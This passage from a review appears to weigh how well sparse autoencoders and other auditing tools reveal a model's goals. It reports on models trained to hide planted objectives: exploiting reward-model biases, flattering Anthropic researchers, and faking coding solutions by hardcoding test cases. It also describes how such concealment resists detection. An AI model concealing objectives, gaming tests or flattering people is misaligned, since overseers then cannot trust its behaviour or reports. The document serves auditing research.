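The most relevant test is spurious correlation removal, because it involves two meaningful concepts that occur together. Researchers train a classifier on biographies in which profession and gender coincide, so it learns to use both. They then set a few gender latents to zero and measure how well the classifier recognises professions. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, the ordinary batch top-k SAE scored 0.035, OrtSAE 0.086, C²R 0.105 and the Matryoshka SAE 0.117. The order is the same as for absorption, and the scores suggest that the new objectives help to separate the parts of a combination. But the benefit may not extend to every model. *SAEBench* found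 no such advantage for Matryoshka SAEs on the much smaller Pythia-160M, and attributed this to that model's weaker grasp of the concepts.

RAVEL, another test, measures whether an intervention can change one attribute of a city or person and leave the others alone. For example, the model should come to treat Paris as a city in Japan but still answer that people there speak French. The attributes of cities are country, continent and language, so they include a real hierarchy. Korznikov and colleagues found equivalent results for ordinary, Matryoshka and orthogonal SAEs, and Jin and colleagues found C²R comparable to ordinary SAEs, so a large fall in first-letter absorption can leave control over meaningful attributes about the same. In *SAEBench*, however, Matryoshka SAEs scored highest.

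The absorption score can improve while a dictionary gets worse. When Jin and colleagues applied their penalty to all pairs of latents instead of only nearest neighbours, absorption fell to 0.026, less than half the normal version's score, but the average similarity between nearest neighbours rose from 0.10 to 0.57 and reconstruction got worse.

For readings of goals, the most serious gap in the score is that O counts only positive contributions. In the dictionary behind the false exclusion, the "animal" latent fires at 2 on dogs and the "dog" latent subtracts 1. If the test were applied to "animal", the main latent would supply more than the activation's own component, so the word would score 0, the best possible. Hedging in a Matryoshka SAE produces a mild form of the same error.

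The same formula is not specific to spelling, so researchers could apply it to "profit" and "the client's profit" if they had labelled texts for both. They would have to record negative contributions separately and repeat the measurement for rarer concepts, whose latents may fall in the last group of a Matryoshka SAE.

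## The view that goals can be investigated without a correct dictionary

An investigator may not need a correct list of a model's concepts to find out what its goals are. Suppose a latent labelled "profit" fires while an assistant drafts a contract. The investigator can ask the assistant to draft contracts in which the profit goes to the client, to a rival or to nobody, and compare the drafts. The comparison doesn't depend on the SAE, which is needed only to suggest that profit is worth testing. A dictionary with split, absorbing and composed latents may be good enough for that.

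Leask and colleagues give similarly practical advice. They recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task, but acknowledge that their methods can't determine which size that is. The choice is easier when researchers already know the right answer for some examples, as they do when the task is to identify a word's first letter. Researchers investigating an unknown goal have no such examples, except in models where someone planted the goal.

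### Discovering concepts and acting on known ones

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. Three of them, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, also proposed the theory of atomic features, but this argument doesn't depend on that theory.

They point out that in the tasks where SAEs did badly, the researcher names the concept in advance. One evaluation they review used 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE latents did no better than those trained on the model's own activations. This isn't surprising, since a reconstruction contains less information than the activations it came from. Steering a model towards a chosen concept also worked better with a simple prompt than with an SAE.

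SAEs did well in tasks where the answer was a concept. In one, researchers studied what makes news headlines attract readers. They trained an SAE on vector representations of the headlines, picked the latents that best predicted readership, and had a language model describe them. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE.

In another case, closer to reading an aim, a model wrote a couplet that rhymed "grab it" in the first line with "rabbit" in the second. Latents for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active as soon as the model had finished the first line. This suggested that it had chosen the rhyme before it began the second line, and interventions confirmed this. Peng, Movva and colleagues note that a latent for all animals would have made this hard to establish. Narrow latents were therefore needed here, although they can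 obscure a general goal.

Proponents of this view tolerate unreliable latents mainly because a researcher who uses a latent to form a hypothesis about a concept can test that hypothesis without the latent. The researcher can label texts for the concept directly and see whether the hypothesis holds. These labels will include occurrences of the concept that the latent misses.

Labelling texts can show whether surprising headlines get more clicks, but it isn't enough to identify a model's goals. To find out whether a model values profit, for example, an investigator has to change who profits and see whether the model's choices change.

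The check can also miss an exclusion. Suppose a model protects every animal except dogs, but absorption makes it look as if it protects all animals. Tests with horses and cats will support that reading. If the investigator picks animals at random and a fifth of the cases involve dogs, ten tests will all miss dogs about 11 per cent of the time. If the exclusion covers only one case in a hundred, a hundred random tests will miss it about 37 per cent of the time. It is better to look for cases where the general latent unexpectedly fails to activate and test those first.

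### Google DeepMind's probes for harmful intent

The negative results that attracted the most attention came from Google DeepMind in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect whether a user wants help with something harmful. Like a combined goal, harmful intent depends on how concepts relate and not just on which ones are present. In some of their harmless prompts, the user quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained.

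They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different sources and with different jailbreaks (text added to a prompt to stop a model from refusing). They expected probes that use a few SAE latents to generalize better to the new prompts, because such probes would be less able to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

The results were the opposite. An ordinary linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, even on the new set. A probe that used a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 latents fit it and worked on further prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the new set. Fine-tuning the SAE on conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

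The latents missed some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations, on a scale where the best probe scored above 0.999. Grouping latents can therefore help with splitting, but it cannot restore information that the dictionary leaves out.

Smith and colleagues consider several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would fail this test. The SAE may also have learned the right concepts badly, missed some of them, or represented misleading correlations as cleanly as the real signal. They suspect a mixture of these, and their team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

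They did find SAEs useful for discovery. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and they corrected the data. The correction also improved the linear probe, which made the comparison harder for the SAE. Other researchers, however, had found similar flaws by reading the texts on which a linear probe responds most strongly.

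Samuel Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed what the probing experiment tests. He argued that a classifier restricted to a few latents might generalise no better than one that uses everything, even if the SAE broke activations down perfectly. Neel Nanda of the DeepMind team replied that he had changed his mind because of several failed applications and faults in the SAEs, including absorption and composition. He also thought that such a large gap showed a failure to find the right concepts, whatever the reason.

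Both still saw a role for SAEs in generating hypotheses. Later that year, Nanda (2025) described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* how his team had moved away from seeking complete explanations of models and towards methods that can be shown to work on measurable tasks. One of his examples was Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model's awareness of being evaluated, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

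### An audit of a planted objective

Marks had led the study that came closest to testing this approach on a motive, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). He and his colleagues gave a model a hidden objective, and teams who didn't know the objective tried to find it.

According to *Diff Mining* (2026), the model had learned 52 false beliefs about the reward models that developers use in training, such as that they give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate, and that they penalise a certain feature of the programming language Kotlin. Further training taught the model to hide these biases. The objective therefore had two levels: a general aim of pleasing reward models, and dozens of particular ways to do it.

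*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Besides SAEs, the techniques included having the model write the user's next message and having it continue raw text outside the chat format, where it might reveal what it had learned to hide as an assistant. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) also lists data analysis among the methods used in such audits.

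*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) says that the teams identified the objective by inspecting active latents. Marks was later more cautious. Semantic search, which finds texts by meaning without using the model's activations, had turned out to be a good baseline in the audit, and he concluded that understanding training data without interpretability tools was easier than he and his colleagues had realised. The audit therefore shows that people can find a planted objective with SAEs among their tools, but it is weaker evidence that they needed the SAEs.

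The teams' success also doesn't mean that a single latent represented the general aim. Latents for chocolate or Kotlin would reveal particular biases, and a latent for reward models would reveal their common subject. But the reward-model latent could also be active in a model that merely knows a lot about reward models. The behavior reflects an objective because the model adds chocolate in order to score well, and a list of active latents doesn't contain that relation. An investigator has to infer the relation and then test it, for example by checking whether the model still adds chocolate after being told that reward models penalize it.

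The same gap appears with a method that uses no SAE. *Diff Mining* looks for tokens whose scores change when a model is fine-tuned. In an open Llama 3.3 70B replication of the audited model, it found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin". "AI" was also among the top tokens, which the researchers take as a sign of the overall theme. The tokens identify the instances and the subject, but the reader has to supply the connection between them.

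### Audits with more models

One audited model can't show how often a tool helps. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built AuditBench, a set of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or scepticism about AI regulation. They taught the behaviours with either example conversations or documents that describe the model as behaving that way, then used one of two further kinds of training to stop the models from confessing.

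An AI agent investigated each model and finished with ten guesses about the model's behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always talk to the model, and the researchers measured how much each additional tool improved the agent's success rate across 16 attempts per model.

For the SAE tool, they ran each model on 50 general prompts and collected the 50 most active latents at every token. A language model then discarded tokens where the latents had no common theme, on the assumption that these tokens were noise. This filter could hide combined goals. If latents for "chocolate" and "reward model" fire together because the model connects them, the filter might discard the token that reveals the objective because the two have no obvious common theme.

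Overall, the SAE tool helped little with any type of model. Conversation alone succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent by having a second model write many openings for the audited model to continue as raw text.

Results for three of the behaviours show where latents can help and where they fall short:

| Hidden behaviour | Result with the SAE tool | Result with other tools |
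|---|---|---|
| Scepticism about AI regulation | Successes rose from 1 to 8 out of 16 | 14 or 15 out of 16 with three other tools |
| Faking solutions to impossible coding problems by hardcoding the test cases | Relevant latents appeared, but the agent didn't work out the behaviour | – |
| Giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers | No help | 14 or 15 out of 16 when the model wrote users' messages |

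These figures come from the models that were easiest to audit. In the first case, the process worked as defenders of SAEs would hope. Latents for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and the answers revealed the bias. In the second case, the agent saw a latent for the input and output formats of programming contests but kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

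The third behaviour is the most like a combined goal, because the model's praise depends on who is asking. None of the tools that read or altered activations helped, probably because general prompts don't mention Anthropic, so no latent for that condition would have fired. Even a perfect dictionary can't reveal a condition that the prompts never meet. Having the model write users' messages worked because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent could then test that condition.

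AuditBench may be too easy in some respects. It allows ten guesses, so nine can be wrong without penalty, whereas a real investigator would have to follow up each false lead. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and interpretable part of a model, so concerning behaviours that emerge more diffusely could be harder to find.

Szablewski and colleagues tested this worry with 61 small models that had harmless planted quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They varied the training method while keeping the strength of each quirk about the same. Models that acquired the quirk during a realistic later stage of ordinary training were often harder to interpret than models fine-tuned on it afterwards. These findings come from four tools other than SAEs. The researchers also tried SAEs but left them out of the main results because they found "little valid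 signal".

In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent looked for planted biases in medical models and could use part of its budget to see the most active latents, with new labels based on clinical texts. These labels are less likely than general ones to mislead the agent about a medical text. But ranking latents by activity can still put those with a large effect far down the list, as in the Kobe Bryant example. The researchers also compared how much different tools revealed across models. One tool that translates activations into words revealed less about gender bias in models that had kept more of their original chat quality, and more about racial bias in models that were more accurate at their medical task. A tool's success with one planted bias may therefore be weak evidence that it will succeed with another.

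### A reward model that computes its score from latents

Developers can remove some of this uncertainty by building the SAE into the system whose values investigators want to read. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* does this for a reward model called SARM.

Its developers first train a top-k SAE on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence so that the latents reflect whole sentences. They then discard all later layers and the SAE's decoder. The score for a response is a weighted sum of the latents that are active on its final token:

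r = z_1 w_1 + z_2 w_2 + … + z_n w_n

During training on human preferences, SARM's encoder stays fixed while the weights w_i and the earlier layers of the language model change. The developers label the latents afterwards, so the labels describe how the latents behave in the finished model.

This sum is exact, unlike a sum over latents in an ordinary model, because there is no reconstruction error and nothing outside the latents can affect the score. On RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models choose between responses, the largest version of SARM scored 73.6, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1. With a random encoder in place of the trained one, the score fell to 68.4, so the SAE's latents contribute to SARM's accuracy.

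The developers also tested whether they could change one of SARM's preferences. They found the latent most closely associated with safe responses and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for safe responses to safety questions rose clearly, while scores for the other responses barely changed. This shows that the latent is fairly specific to safe responses, but not that it fires on all of them. If safety were split over ten latents, changing one weight would still raise the scores of some safe responses and leave those of others unchanged.

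None of these experiments tests for splitting, absorption or composition, and an exact sum doesn't prevent them. If the "dog" latent has absorbed "animal", SARM needs the same misleading weights to score correctly as a dictionary attached to an ordinary model would.

Some of the labels are also doubtful. SARM gives a positive weight to a latent that GPT-4o labelled "ethical considerations". One of the latent's three example texts warns against asking for sensitive information, but another just invites the user to ask further questions. The latent might partly represent polite endings, in which case the positive weight would reward politeness as well as ethics.

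### Checks for each kind of error

An investigator can reduce the risk from all three errors by choosing checks suited to each. Suppose several latents suggest that an assistant pursues its client's profit.

To handle feature splitting, the investigator can group all latents that seem to concern profit, including those with narrow labels such as profits in company reports. In the DeepMind results, groups that did well on familiar prompts did worse on new ones, which is a reason to test the group on unfamiliar texts.

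Comparing dictionaries of several widths can help with splitting, absorption and composition. A small dictionary may have a "profit" latent where a larger one has only narrower latents, and a larger one may separate concepts that a small one merges. But agreement between two widths is weak evidence, because both may have absorbed the same parent. Varying the sparsity also helps. The first-letter latents that disappeared at a medium width didn't disappear when Peng, Kleinberg and Garg allowed more active latents.

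A supervised probe is the best check for absorption because it measures recall. The investigator trains it on labelled texts about profit, including the client's profit, and compares it with the "profit" latent. Suppose the probe detects 96 per cent of the texts about the client's profit but the latent fires on only 12 per cent, although both detect almost all texts about a rival's profit. The latent's misses are then concentrated in one child concept, the client's profit. If another latent supplies the missing "profit" direction on those texts, absorption is the likely cause.

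Composed latents and joint goals require joint ablations. Testing every pair of active latents is impractical, but an SAE can help by suggesting which concepts to test. If an investigator narrows the question to three concepts, trying every combination takes only eight runs. The investigator should remove the probe's direction for each concept, not just the latent with that name. On a text about the client's profit, an absorbed "profit" latent is already inactive, so setting it to zero would change nothing and could make profit look irrelevant. However, if the directions for "client" and "profit" overlap, removing one also removes part of the other.

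The probe depends on examples that separate the concept from whatever usually accompanies it. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in situations where such examples are hard to obtain. A model might tell people what it believes is correct, or what it thinks they believe is correct, and ordinary data may not distinguish the two. An assistant might pursue its client's profit, or only what the client will believe is profit. Without examples in which the two possibilities differ, the investigator has to choose latents by their labels, and splitting, absorption and composition matter again. One reader doubted that this problem would arise often if researchers put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

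### Goals that no latent suggests

The main objection to relying on discovery is that it can't show that nothing was missed. An overseer may want to know whether a model has any dangerous goal at all, as well as whether it cares about profit. Marks observes that many people valued SAEs as a step towards "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on a complete and accurate account of what a model computes. Absorption is particularly damaging to that plan because it hides exceptions.

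Marks replies that it isn't clear that complete, detailed interpretability would be much more valuable than vague, approximate interpretability. He thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, a crude version should already be useful. Other methods can't guarantee completeness either. Talking with a model can fail to reveal a goal that depends on an unusual situation, so a tool that finds some of those goals is worth having even if it misses others.

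A failed search is more reassuring the more often the tool finds goals that are there. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a certain hidden goal, and that the tool never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds such goals half the time, as the SAE tool did for scepticism about AI regulation, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 5 per cent. If the tool succeeds in 14 of 16 attempts, a failed search lowers it to 1.4 per cent.

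Researchers can measure these success rates because they planted the goals, but the rates may not apply to goals that arise in ordinary training. Even within AuditBench, average success across tools ranged from 51 per cent for the easiest type of model to 22 per cent for the hardest. Using several tools helps only to the extent that they miss different goals. For example, an SAE and a probe trained on the same general prompts would both miss a goal that those prompts never elicit.
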